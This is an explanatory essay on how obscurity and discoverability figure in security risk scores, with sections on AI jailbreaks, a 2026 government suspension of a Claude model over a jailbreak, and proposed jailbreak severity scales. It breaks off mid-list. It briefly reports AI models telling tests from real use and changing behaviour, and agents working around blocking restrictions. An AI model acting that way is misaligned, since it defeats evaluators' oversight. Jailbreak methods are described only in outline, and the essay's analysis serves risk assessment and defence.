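# Obscurity and AI risk when attackers can search for flaws automatically

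## What it means for a flaw to be hard to find

Software and AI systems contain flaws, which are weaknesses that can cause harm if someone exploits them or runs into them by accident. Some are found within days of a product's release, while others go unnoticed for a decade or more. Common sense suggests that a serious flaw poses less risk if almost nobody could find it, and some risk-scoring schemes lower a flaw's rating for that reason. Cryptographers have distrusted this idea since the nineteenth century. The issue matters again because AI programs can now search for flaws, and because AI models have flaws of their own that differ from bugs in ordinary code.

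A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method for using it, often a short program. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate jobs, and either can be harder.

Developers fit AI models with safeguards meant to stop them from giving dangerous help, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some models are also open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) and run the model on their own machines. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on such a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting a particular line or function, but a model's tendency to comply with a cleverly worded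 request can't be traced to a single place like that.

### From flaw to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives nearly the same definition in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for federal agencies. The simplest such combination is a product, risk = harm × probability.

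That single probability covers several events that must all happen. NIST's method already splits it in two, as the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains: the likelihood that an attack begins, and the likelihood that it then does damage. For a flaw that nobody has yet reported, a finer division is more useful:

1. Someone searches the system, or uses it in a way that could bring the flaw up.
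2. That person or program finds the flaw.
3. The finder is able to cause harm with it.
4. The finder does so before anyone fixes it.

The probability of harm is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Discoverability, meaning how easily a given kind of searcher finds a given flaw, affects only step 2.

Consider a hypothetical flaw that would do $10 million of damage if exploited. Over a year, there is a 50% chance that someone searches for it, a 2% chance that the search succeeds, a 50% chance that the finder can use the flaw, and an 80% chance that they use it before it is fixed. Multiplied together, these give a 0.4% chance of damage and an expected loss of $40,000. If a better search tool raises the 2% to 40%, the expected loss rises to $800,000, even though the flaw, the damage it would do and the speed of repair stay the same.

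In practice, the factors affect one another. More people search when they expect flaws to be easy to find, and a flaw that is hard for attackers to find may also be hard for defenders to find, which affects whether it is fixed before attackers find it. These effects belong in the estimates for steps 1 and 4. An assessor who lowers the step 2 estimate because a flaw is obscure, but leaves the other steps unchanged, may be counting only the ways obscurity reduces risk.

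The number at step 2 also depends on the searcher. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 100 attempts and 99.995% after 100,000. So "hard to find" means hard to find for a given searcher at a given level of effort. NIST describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time", because systems and threats change. An estimate of discoverability goes out of date whenever search gets easier, even if the system hasn't changed.

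### Three things called obscurity

Obscurity is protection that depends on others not knowing a system's design or flaws. People use the word for three situations, and the protection fails differently in each.

A flaw can be hard to find because the system's design is secret, as when a company keeps its source code private or does not say how its filters work. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, treat a closed system as one that takes more work to examine than an open one. This framing is helpful because it implies that secrecy makes flaws harder to find, but not impossible. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that secrecy can create real extra work, since an attacker who does not know how a well-built system works must first find out. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because that gives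 the owner a false sense of security.

An unpublished flaw is one that somebody has found but not made public. The protection comes from that person's silence, and the design itself may be entirely public. The vendor may know about the flaw and keep quiet while preparing a fix. If only an attacker knows, specialists call it a zero-day, because the vendor has had no days to repair it.

A flaw can also be hard to find because nobody has examined the system in the right way, or at all, even if the system has no secrets. In the mid-1990s, Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* reviewed a series of errors in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. These protocols typically consist of two to five messages, and their designers had published them. Even so, one from 1982 had a flaw that let the recipient of a message pose as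 its sender, and no one noticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham had helped to design, had a flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen.

Specialists disagree about how much obscurity helps security. Eugene Spafford helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" around 1990, but later partly defended obscurity. In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post for CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, Spafford argued that most systems of the day did have security through obscurity, "and it works!" A flaw that no attacker has found is not yet doing harm, and probing a hidden design takes effort and may reveal the attack. Hall and colleagues start from the opposite view, that the vulnerability is the existence of the flaw, whether or not anyone has found an attack.

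In terms of the four steps, Spafford is saying that the number at step 2 is often low, and Hall and colleagues are saying that it is not zero and that the owner does not control it. Both can be right. Spafford also warned vendors against depending on secrecy as their primary protection, and expected determined opponents to defeat attempts to suppress a known flaw indefinitely. How long the number stays low is still in dispute, and depends on what keeps it low. A design stays secret until someone leaks it, steals it or patiently reconstructs it. An unpublished flaw stays private until someone talks or a second party finds it independently. An unexamined system is protected only by a shortage of attention, so automated search threatens this kind of protection most directly.

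### Why a secret key is not obscurity

A fair objection is that all security rests on secrets. Spafford counted passwords as a form of obscurity, and if hiding a password is sound practice, it is not clear why hiding a design should be suspect.

The usual answer goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In the translation given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cipher system "must not require secrecy", and an enemy who steals it should gain nothing that matters. Only the key, the short piece of information that sets the cipher for a particular user, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Under both formulations, designers should work as though the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

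A key differs from a hidden design in that the number of possibilities is known. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so someone trying them one by one needs about 2^127 (1.7 × 10^38) guesses on average. At a trillion guesses a second, that takes about five billion billion years. A wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in a comment on Spafford's post that one can calculate the odds that an adversary guesses a random key, but there is no hope of calculating the odds that the adversary guesses the design. The estimate of search time holds only if the key is random and the cipher offers no shortcut. The belief that there is no shortcut rests on years of failed public attacks, and ciphers have been broken before.

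A key is also easy to replace, which was Kerckhoffs's third requirement. If a key leaks, the owner can restore full protection by picking a new one, whereas replacing a leaked secret design requires building another.

Jailbreaks have neither property. The difficulty of finding one depends on the share of inputs that work and how much an attacker learns from the ones that fail, not on the number of possible inputs, which is vastly larger than 2^128. Nobody has shown that either factor guarantees a minimum search effort, and there are signs that the effort can be low. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had only ten attempts, though the skill behind each attempt is also search effort.

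All evidence from attacks on safeguards has the same asymmetry. A successful jailbreak sets an upper limit on the effort an attack needs, but a failed search doesn't set a lower limit. If a team of testers spends a thousand hours without success, that shows only that those people, using those methods, would need more than a thousand hours. Another method might take ten minutes. Developers also can't replace a model the way they would replace a key. They have to change the model or its filters, and the fix doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

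### Three kinds of searcher

A flaw can come up by chance in ordinary use, a person or program can search for it, or the AI model that contains it can run into it or look for it. Anderson and Needham illustrated the first two cases by saying that most engineers program Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while security engineers program Satan's, where an opponent picks the worst moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, makes the same distinction between random faults and "an intelligent and malicious adversary".

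Against chance, rarity protects in a way that one can calculate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p that a given query draws a harmful output from a model. Over n queries, the probability of at least one such output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose each query has a one in ten million chance of triggering a failure. A test of 1,000 queries then has a 0.01% chance of showing the failure, while a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce it about a hundred times daily. Rarity therefore protects an individual user very well, but protects users as a whole much less. Making a failure rarer still helps, because halving the rate halves the number of incidents. A person who hits a flaw by accident may also not notice it, or may not want to exploit it, although Park and Park point out that people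 discover software vulnerabilities by accident fairly often.

Jones and colleagues also showed that developers can forecast such failures before they appear. They estimated p for each query in a small test, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to much larger numbers of queries. With 900 test queries they predicted the highest p among 90,000, and in the misuse experiments 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who do not adapt to what they see. Both assumptions are reasonable when failures occur by chance, but a deliberate attacker violates them.

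A calculation in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* shows that a flaw's rarity may offer little protection against such an attacker. The example is a large program with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours of use. A single user would meet any particular bug about once in 114,000 years of continuous use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug a year, since any of the million will do. The defender tests for ten million hours a year but has to find that same bug. Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it after a year at 10%, but the stated rates make it about 1%.

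The result depends on there being many flaws. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, as Anderson allows, the attacker needs a hundred times the effort. A single repair may also remove a whole class of bugs. If the program had only one flaw, the attacker's 1,000 hours would have one chance in a million of finding it, and rarity would be a strong defence. But the attacker in this example searches blindly, whereas real attackers read code, follow up near misses and change their approach. Once they find a flaw, they can trigger it whenever they like, however rarely it occurs in ordinary use.

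When the model itself is the searcher, test results can be misleading. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report by Bengio and colleagues, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response. This ability is not itself a search for flaws, but it means that a failure can be absent from testing for a reason other than rarity. If a model behaves badly only when nothing marks the situation as a test, a million clean test runs are no more reassuring than a thousand, and the formula above, applied to test results, gives a probability near zero for a failure that may be common in use. A model working through a long task on its own can also try one approach after another when a restriction blocks it. It may then reach a gap that no ordinary user would have found, even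 though nobody set out to attack the system.

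## How risk scores count the difficulty of finding a flaw

Security teams seldom separately estimate the four probabilities that link a flaw to the harm it does. They often have hundreds of flaws to sort and little data about any of them, so they rate each flaw on a few short scales and combine the ratings into a score. Some scoring schemes include discoverability, the best-known one leaves it out, and the laboratories that certify security products measure it in months of an attacker's time. A dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US government led to a scheme for jailbreaks in mid-2026.

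### DREAD and the objection to it

DREAD is a scoring method from Microsoft. According to *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a course text, Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team started it, and Michael Howard and David LeBlanc published it in the second edition of their book *Writing Secure Code* (2003, though some sources give 2002). The name is an acronym for the five things an assessor rates:

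- Damage potential: how much harm an attack would do.
- Reproducibility: how reliably the attack works.
- Exploitability: how much effort and skill the attack takes.
- Affected users: how many people it would hit.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could find the flaw.

In the original method, the assessor scores each of the five parts from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, and averages the scores. If the assessor rates discoverability case by case, like the other four parts, a flaw that is hard to find gets a low discoverability score, which lowers its overall score.

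Critics object that lowering a risk score because a flaw is hard to find gives the system's owner credit for obscurity. The data-security company Cyral notes that many security professionals believe anyone who puts in enough effort can find any vulnerability. A lower score can also make the flaw more likely to be found, because the team will fix it later and attackers will have more time to look.

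Cyral reports that in Howard and LeBlanc's version of DREAD, assessors always rated discoverability 10, so a flaw's score was not reduced for being hard to find. *Improving Web Application Security*, a later Microsoft book, replaced the ten-point scale with a three-point one and no longer assumed the maximum for discoverability. A security group for OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, then allowed scores of zero. On the course text's scale, a flaw that is hard to discover gets 0 and one visible in a web address bar or form gets 10. The objection is therefore fair against DREAD as many people have since used it, but not against the method as Howard and LeBlanc applied it.

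The other response is to drop the fifth part, discoverability. Cyral comes close to this, suggesting that discoverability should at best count toward the scores for reproducibility and exploitability.

Suppose an assessor rates a flaw 9 for damage, 9 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 9 for affected users and 2 for discoverability, which averages 7.4. A second flaw gets 7 on each of the first four parts and 10 for discoverability, which averages 7.6, so a team using all five ratings would fix the second flaw first. If discoverability is fixed at 10 for every flaw, the team would instead start with the first flaw, which now averages 9.0 to the second's 7.6. Dropping discoverability also puts the first flaw ahead, by 8.75 to 7.0.

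Dropping discoverability and fixing it at 10 always rank flaws in the same order, because either way the order depends only on the other four ratings. But fixing it at 10 raises every score that isn't already at the maximum, and it raises the scores of trivial flaws most. A flaw rated 2 on each of the other four scores 3.6 instead of 2.0, which matters if the team has a rule such as fixing everything above 3.

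Averaging also limits how much discoverability can affect the score. Raising it from 1 to 10 adds only 1.8 points to the average. In a product of probabilities, the same factor could change the risk many times over. In the earlier example of a flaw that would do $10 million of damage, raising the chance of a successful search from 2% to 40% multiplied the expected loss by twenty. A new search tool that made discovery twenty times more likely would raise the DREAD score by less than two points. Obscurity lowers the score just as little. Even if the assessor were certain that nobody would ever find the first flaw above, its average could not fall below 7.2.

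Always rating discoverability 10 assumes that the search is certain to succeed. In the $10 million example, this raises the expected loss from $40,000 to $2 million. The assessor gets a safe upper limit without having to guess the chance of success, but if the 2% estimate was right, that limit is 50 times too high.

### Ease of discovery in the OWASP rating

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a risk rating method that keeps discoverability as a factor and rates it for a particular group of attackers. The assessor first picks a group of likely attackers, then rates eight factors from 0 to 9 and averages them to get a likelihood. Four factors describe the attackers, such as their skill and motive. The other four describe the flaw: how easily this group could discover it, how easily they could exploit it, how widely known it already is among them, and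 how likely the owner is to detect an attack.

Ease of discovery gets 1 if finding the flaw is practically impossible, 3 if it is difficult, 7 if it is easy and 9 if automated tools can do it. The top rating therefore depends on what search tools can do at the time. When a tool that can find the flaw appears, an assessor who follows the scale has to raise the rating, even if nobody has changed the program in years. The old rating remains until someone redoes the assessment.

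Ease of discovery is one of eight factors averaged to give the likelihood, so moving it from its lowest to its highest listed value adds only one point. Awareness, the factor for how widely attackers know of the flaw, can add another. If the other six factors average 6, the likelihood is 4.75 when both are at 1, and 6.75 when both are at 9. OWASP rates the first figure medium and the second high. Likelihood and impact are then combined in a grid, where this change moves a high-impact flaw from "high" to "critical". A two-point change affects the final rating only if it crosses a boundary between likelihood levels.

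### Why CVSS leaves the search out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), is the usual way to state how serious a software vulnerability is. According to FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, its output includes numerical severity scores, which run from 0 to 10.

In CVSS version 3.1, attack complexity covers conditions outside the attacker's control that must hold before an attack can work. For example, the attacker may have to win a race between two processes or get into a position to intercept traffic. Attack complexity is the part of CVSS that looks most like discoverability, but it doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find, because someone who already knows everything about the flaw still faces these obstacles. A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without a password or a user's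 help, and that gives full control of the affected system, scores 9.8 if attack complexity is low and 8.1 if it is high.

CVSS scores do not account for how long a flaw took to find. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, which is close to Shannon's rule that the enemy knows the system. Assessors mostly apply CVSS to vulnerabilities that someone has already found and reported. For a flaw that nobody has found yet, a CVSS score describes how severe it would be once found.

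CVSS version 4.0 added a separate metric called attack requirements (CISO2CISO, *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023). It took over circumstances such as a race between processes from attack complexity, which now covers the work of getting around defences built into the target. Neither metric includes the effort of finding the flaw. To set the scores, the developers sorted 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and had experts rank the groups by severity. CVSS scores therefore reflect a ranking, so a score of 8 doesn't mean a flaw is twice as risky as one that scores 4.

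Leaving out discovery is defensible if people use the CVSS score only to measure severity, but many have used it to decide what to fix first. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticizes CVSS for ignoring whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. It also covers vulnerabilities that are already published, so it estimates the chance of exploitation after discovery.

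### Certificates that count an attacker's time

Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and network equipment. Its evaluators do count search effort, and in more detail than any of the schemes above. They rate the "attack potential" that an attack would require by adding up points for five factors. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual has these values:

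| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
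| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with basic potential could succeed. A total of 10 to 13 means the attack takes "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 moderate, and 20 to 24 high. A total of 25 or more is "beyond high". Elapsed time includes the time needed to identify the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out.

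The third factor gives explicit credit for a secret design. An attack that depends on information only a few people at the manufacturer have gets 11 points, slightly more than it would get for taking three months of work. Kerckhoffs would have given no credit for this secrecy, but the evaluators do at least grade it by how tightly the manufacturer controls the information.

These totals determine whether a product can hold a certificate despite known flaws. Sistany (2026) explains in *After Cheap Discovery* that evaluators separate exploitable vulnerabilities from residual ones. A residual vulnerability is real and unrepaired, but the evaluators judge that only an attacker above the certified level could use it. That judgement includes an assumption about how much an attacker can do in an hour. Sistany objects that certifiers revisit certificates when the product changes or its lifecycle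 ends, "and not when attackers become cheaper".

A hypothetical attack requires two months of an expert's work, sensitive design information, an easy window of opportunity and specialised equipment. It scores 7 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 25 points, which is just inside the "beyond high" range. If an AI system lets a proficient attacker do the same work in a week, the total falls to 1 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 16. The attack then requires only moderate attack potential, although the product and its certificate have not changed.

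Sistany's objection is strongest for software products, where time and expertise make up most of the total score. Attacks on a smart card can also require laboratory equipment and physical access, which a language model does not provide. The European Union's certification scheme, in use since 2025, offers a partial remedy by allowing an unchanged product to be reassessed when the threats to it change. But someone has to request the reassessment, and until then buyers see the old rating.

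### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Nobody designed these schemes for jailbreaks, and in June 2026 there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

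Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

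The government published little of its reasoning. CNAS reports that officials described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards, and that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people who said the concern was that the jailbreak let Fable 5 write "proofs of concept", short programs showing that an attacker can exploit a vulnerability. There was a reasonable case for alarm. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safeguards were the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and one demonstration of a bypass shows only some of what the bypass makes possible.

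Anthropic thought the finding was far too small to justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The statement said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic argued that if regulators withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing advanced models.

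Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models also found the same vulnerabilities. Axios reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work.

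These tests are good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique, since they can't show what else it might have unlocked in Fable 5. Anthropic says that it exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this. The end of the suspension doesn't settle what the technique could unlock, because by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

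Resilient Cyber says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the 99% figure. Anthropic is less specific, saying that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Along with the return of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it.

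Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up such experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth of capability gain: how many kinds of target or attack the technique works for. One that works for a single vulnerability scores 0.
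- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

If the capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the assessment ends. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Assessors may not lower this level, but they may raise it if they think the total understates the danger, for example because a fix will take a long time or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with another.

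Anthropic gives a full score for discoverability to a technique that is public or "so easy to find that it might as well be public". The score is 0 for a technique that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Techniques that hired testers would find with a standard effort fall in between, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Discoverability covers access to the jailbreak itself, while whether an attacker could get the same result from another tool counts under capability gain.

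The definition does not distinguish between a flaw that is hard to find and one that its finder has kept quiet, although someone else may be able to find the latter in an afternoon. If a jailbreak is easy to find but only one discreet researcher has reported it, the wording supports either a full score or a score of 0. The full score is safer, because the researcher's silence does not slow anyone else's search.

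The addition can work quite differently from DREAD's average, though the two may look alike. If every point on every axis multiplies risk by the same factor, adding points multiplies risks, just as adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them. If each point doubled the risk, for example, three extra points for discoverability would multiply it by eight. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since the levels are exponential and it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But nobody has shown that a point of discoverability raises risk as much as a point of capability gain. Testers can at least estimate what the search costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported breaking the safeguards of two leading models for under $300 each, while Fable 5's held.

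Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the vulnerability that month, when no other tool could. Both are rated higher than a third example, in which a present-day model finds it. The third is rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. Mitchell reports other examples, including a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a kind of database attack that common tutorials teach, rated CJS-0.

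As the Log4Shell examples show, a rating can fall even if the model doesn't change, because other tools catch up. A rating can also rise as a technique becomes easier to discover, since one that took months to find may be on a public forum a week later. A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and someone has to redo it when other tools improve or the technique's discoverability changes.

Obscurity can lower or raise a score on this scale. A jailbreak scores lower if it is hard to find, but Anthropic may raise the rating if the model has revealed a critical software vulnerability that was hard to find. These rules are consistent because a vulnerability that nobody could find before gives an attacker something new, which makes the jailbreak more valuable.

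If Amazon's technique really amounted to asking the model to fix the flaws in some code, it would probably have scored high for discoverability. But on Anthropic's evidence the capability gain was 0, which makes a jailbreak CJS-0 however easy it is to find. An official who thought the technique unlocked more than the demonstration showed would have scored the gain above 0, and the other three axes would then have raised the level. Using the scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but it would not have resolved that disagreement.

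### Criticism and rival scales

Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a reasonable start but expects them to have the same problem as CVSS. A score for the technique alone leaves out what the jailbroken model can do. The same jailbreak is a minor problem in a customer-service chatbot and a serious one in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. Each organisation would have to adjust the score to its own circumstances, and Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

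A single risk score for a jailbreak can't represent both its discoverability and the damage it can do. An attacker who finds a jailbreak on a public chatbot may be able to use it against a more powerful deployment of the same model. The effort of finding it therefore depends on the easiest place to search, while the damage depends on the most powerful deployment where it works.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared. *Universality* and *unlocks* roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. *Depth* is new, and measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. The fourth axis, *diffusion*, measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. At the lowest level, only a single sophisticated team can. At higher levels,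 moderately capable groups share methods, then anyone can read the technique online, and finally anyone can read a ready-made prompt online.

Diffusion is easier to observe than discoverability, because an assessor can check what people have published and who has reproduced it. Measuring diffusion also distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, which takes no skill to copy. But diffusion is a poor guide to the risk from a jailbreak that one team found last week and many others could find next week, so the assessor still has to estimate how hard it is to find. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would do the assessment, reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models from several developers. If this process had existed in early June, the government could have made the comparison with weaker models before it acted, instead of Anthropic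 making it afterwards.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI companies should own the scale that others use to judge their models, just as people would distrust scores that software vendors maintained for their own products. The article favours a neutral owner such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author has a stake in the answer as a founding member of that project. Developers have continued their own work. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The proposal has broader backing than one from a single company and its partners, but the Forum still belongs to the firms whose models it would rate.

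## Whether a secret design deters attackers or defenders more

Common Criteria evaluators give a product credit for keeping its design secret, which makes sense if secrecy mainly deters attackers. But it also deters independent researchers, who would report flaws so the owner could fix them. If researchers give up more readily than attackers do, secrecy can make a successful attack more likely. Specialists have argued about this for decades, mostly from experience. In October 2026, Park and Park published a mathematical model that favours openness under certain conditions, which AI may change.

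### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, points out that Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system was meant to guard against an attacker with unlimited powers of logic and observation. Real attackers have limits, so the extra work that a secret design creates for them has some defensive value. Spafford's post for CERIAS gives military systems and trade secrets as examples of using secrecy this way.

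Secrecy works best against attackers who don't care whom they hit. They tend to scan the internet for systems with standard settings and skip anything unusual. *Escaping the crowded echo chamber*, a blog post defending obscurity as an extra layer of security, describes how a non-default setting spared its author's site from a mass attack. An AI agent could keep trying other settings, but each attempt costs money. An attacker who wants to break into one particular system is harder to divert, because no other target will do.

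Bellovin and Bush (2002) made the classic case against secrecy in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, arguing that hiding flaws makes it less likely that anyone will fix them and more likely that criminals will exploit them. Park and Park add that owners may take less care when nobody can check their work, and that customers who don't know about a flaw can't judge their risk. They also note that AI companies now justify keeping their models secret with arguments similar to those for security through obscurity.

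Simson Garfinkel, who wrote *Practical Unix Security* with Spafford, pointed out in a comment on the CERIAS post that public source code is safer only if people audit it, find the flaws and get them fixed. If no defender reads the code, publishing it only makes the flaws easier for attackers to find.

Spafford accepts obscurity as one layer of protection but not as the foundation. He calls security that rests mainly on a secret "brittle", Schneier's term, because little protection remains once the secret is out. An attacker who learns the secret quietly can also use it for a long time before the owner notices. Spafford recommends building several levels of protection, so that a system can survive the discovery of a flaw until someone fixes it.

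Suppose 100 attackers approach a system whose unusual design deters 90 of them, and its other defences stop 95% of the rest. An average of 0.5 attackers get through. If the design leaks, all 100 continue and an average of five get through. A second system has the same unusual design but no other defences, so ten attackers get through while the design is secret and all 100 do once it leaks. Secrecy deters 90 attackers in both cases, but only the first system is still protected after a leak.

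### A game between good and bad hackers

Park and Park describe their analysis as the first game-theoretic treatment of security by obscurity, although Pavlovic had already used games to study the subject in 2011. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while bad hackers exploit it or sell it. Whoever finds a flaw first "wins" the system. Examining a closed system takes effort, while examining an open one takes none. An owner can make a system more open by publishing its code or documentation, promising not to sue researchers, or paying for reports.

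When several hackers examine the same system, hacker i wins with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / Σ_j w(s_j).

Here s_i is the hacker's skill, w gives more skilled hackers a higher weight, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. A hacker with weight 3 competing against one with weight 1 wins 75% of the time. If two more hackers with weight 1 join, this falls to 50%. A system therefore offers each hacker less as it attracts more of them, an effect Park and Park call congestion.

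In the model, good and bad hackers have the same range of skill, but bad hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw. Park and Park base the second assumption on interviews with security researchers, one of whom described an offer for a flaw as "life-changing money". Researchers who report flaws usually get a smaller reward, some professional credit and the satisfaction of having helped.

As a simplified example, suppose examining a single closed system costs 2, a find is worth 10 to an attacker and 3 to a defender, and each expects to win half the time. The attacker expects to gain 5 − 2 = 3, so it examines the system. The defender expects 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it does not. The same cost deters only the defender because a find is worth less to it. Park and Park call this effect "selection".

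The example leaves out the choice between systems. In the full model, a hacker may prefer a closed system because fewer hackers compete there. A hacker chooses it when the improvement in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of a find, exceeds the cost. With the numbers above, the chance must improve by more than 20 percentage points for an attacker (2 ÷ 10) and more than 67 for a defender (2 ÷ 3). If the improvement is between those figures, attackers choose the closed system and defenders choose the open one.

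### What the model proves

Park and Park modeled two hackers choosing between two systems that differ only in openness. They proved that if someone finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be bad when the system is closed. The proof assumes that, for a bad hacker, finding a flaw is worth at least twice the cost of examining the system. If it is worth less, both hackers may examine only the open system, which is what supporters of secrecy hope for.

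The factor of two comes from what a hacker could gain by switching systems. When both hackers examine the open system, a hacker of the lowest skill expects to win less than half the time. That hacker could switch to the closed system, win for certain, and keep at least half the value of the find after subtracting the cost. So the two won't both stay in the open system.

This first result applies only when someone finds a flaw. A closed system might attract a worse mix of hackers and still be safer, because hardly anyone examines it. Park and Park therefore built larger models with a random number of hackers, whose motivation varies. If the average number of hackers is large enough, two further results hold:

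- A good hacker is more likely to be the first finder in an open system than in a closed one.
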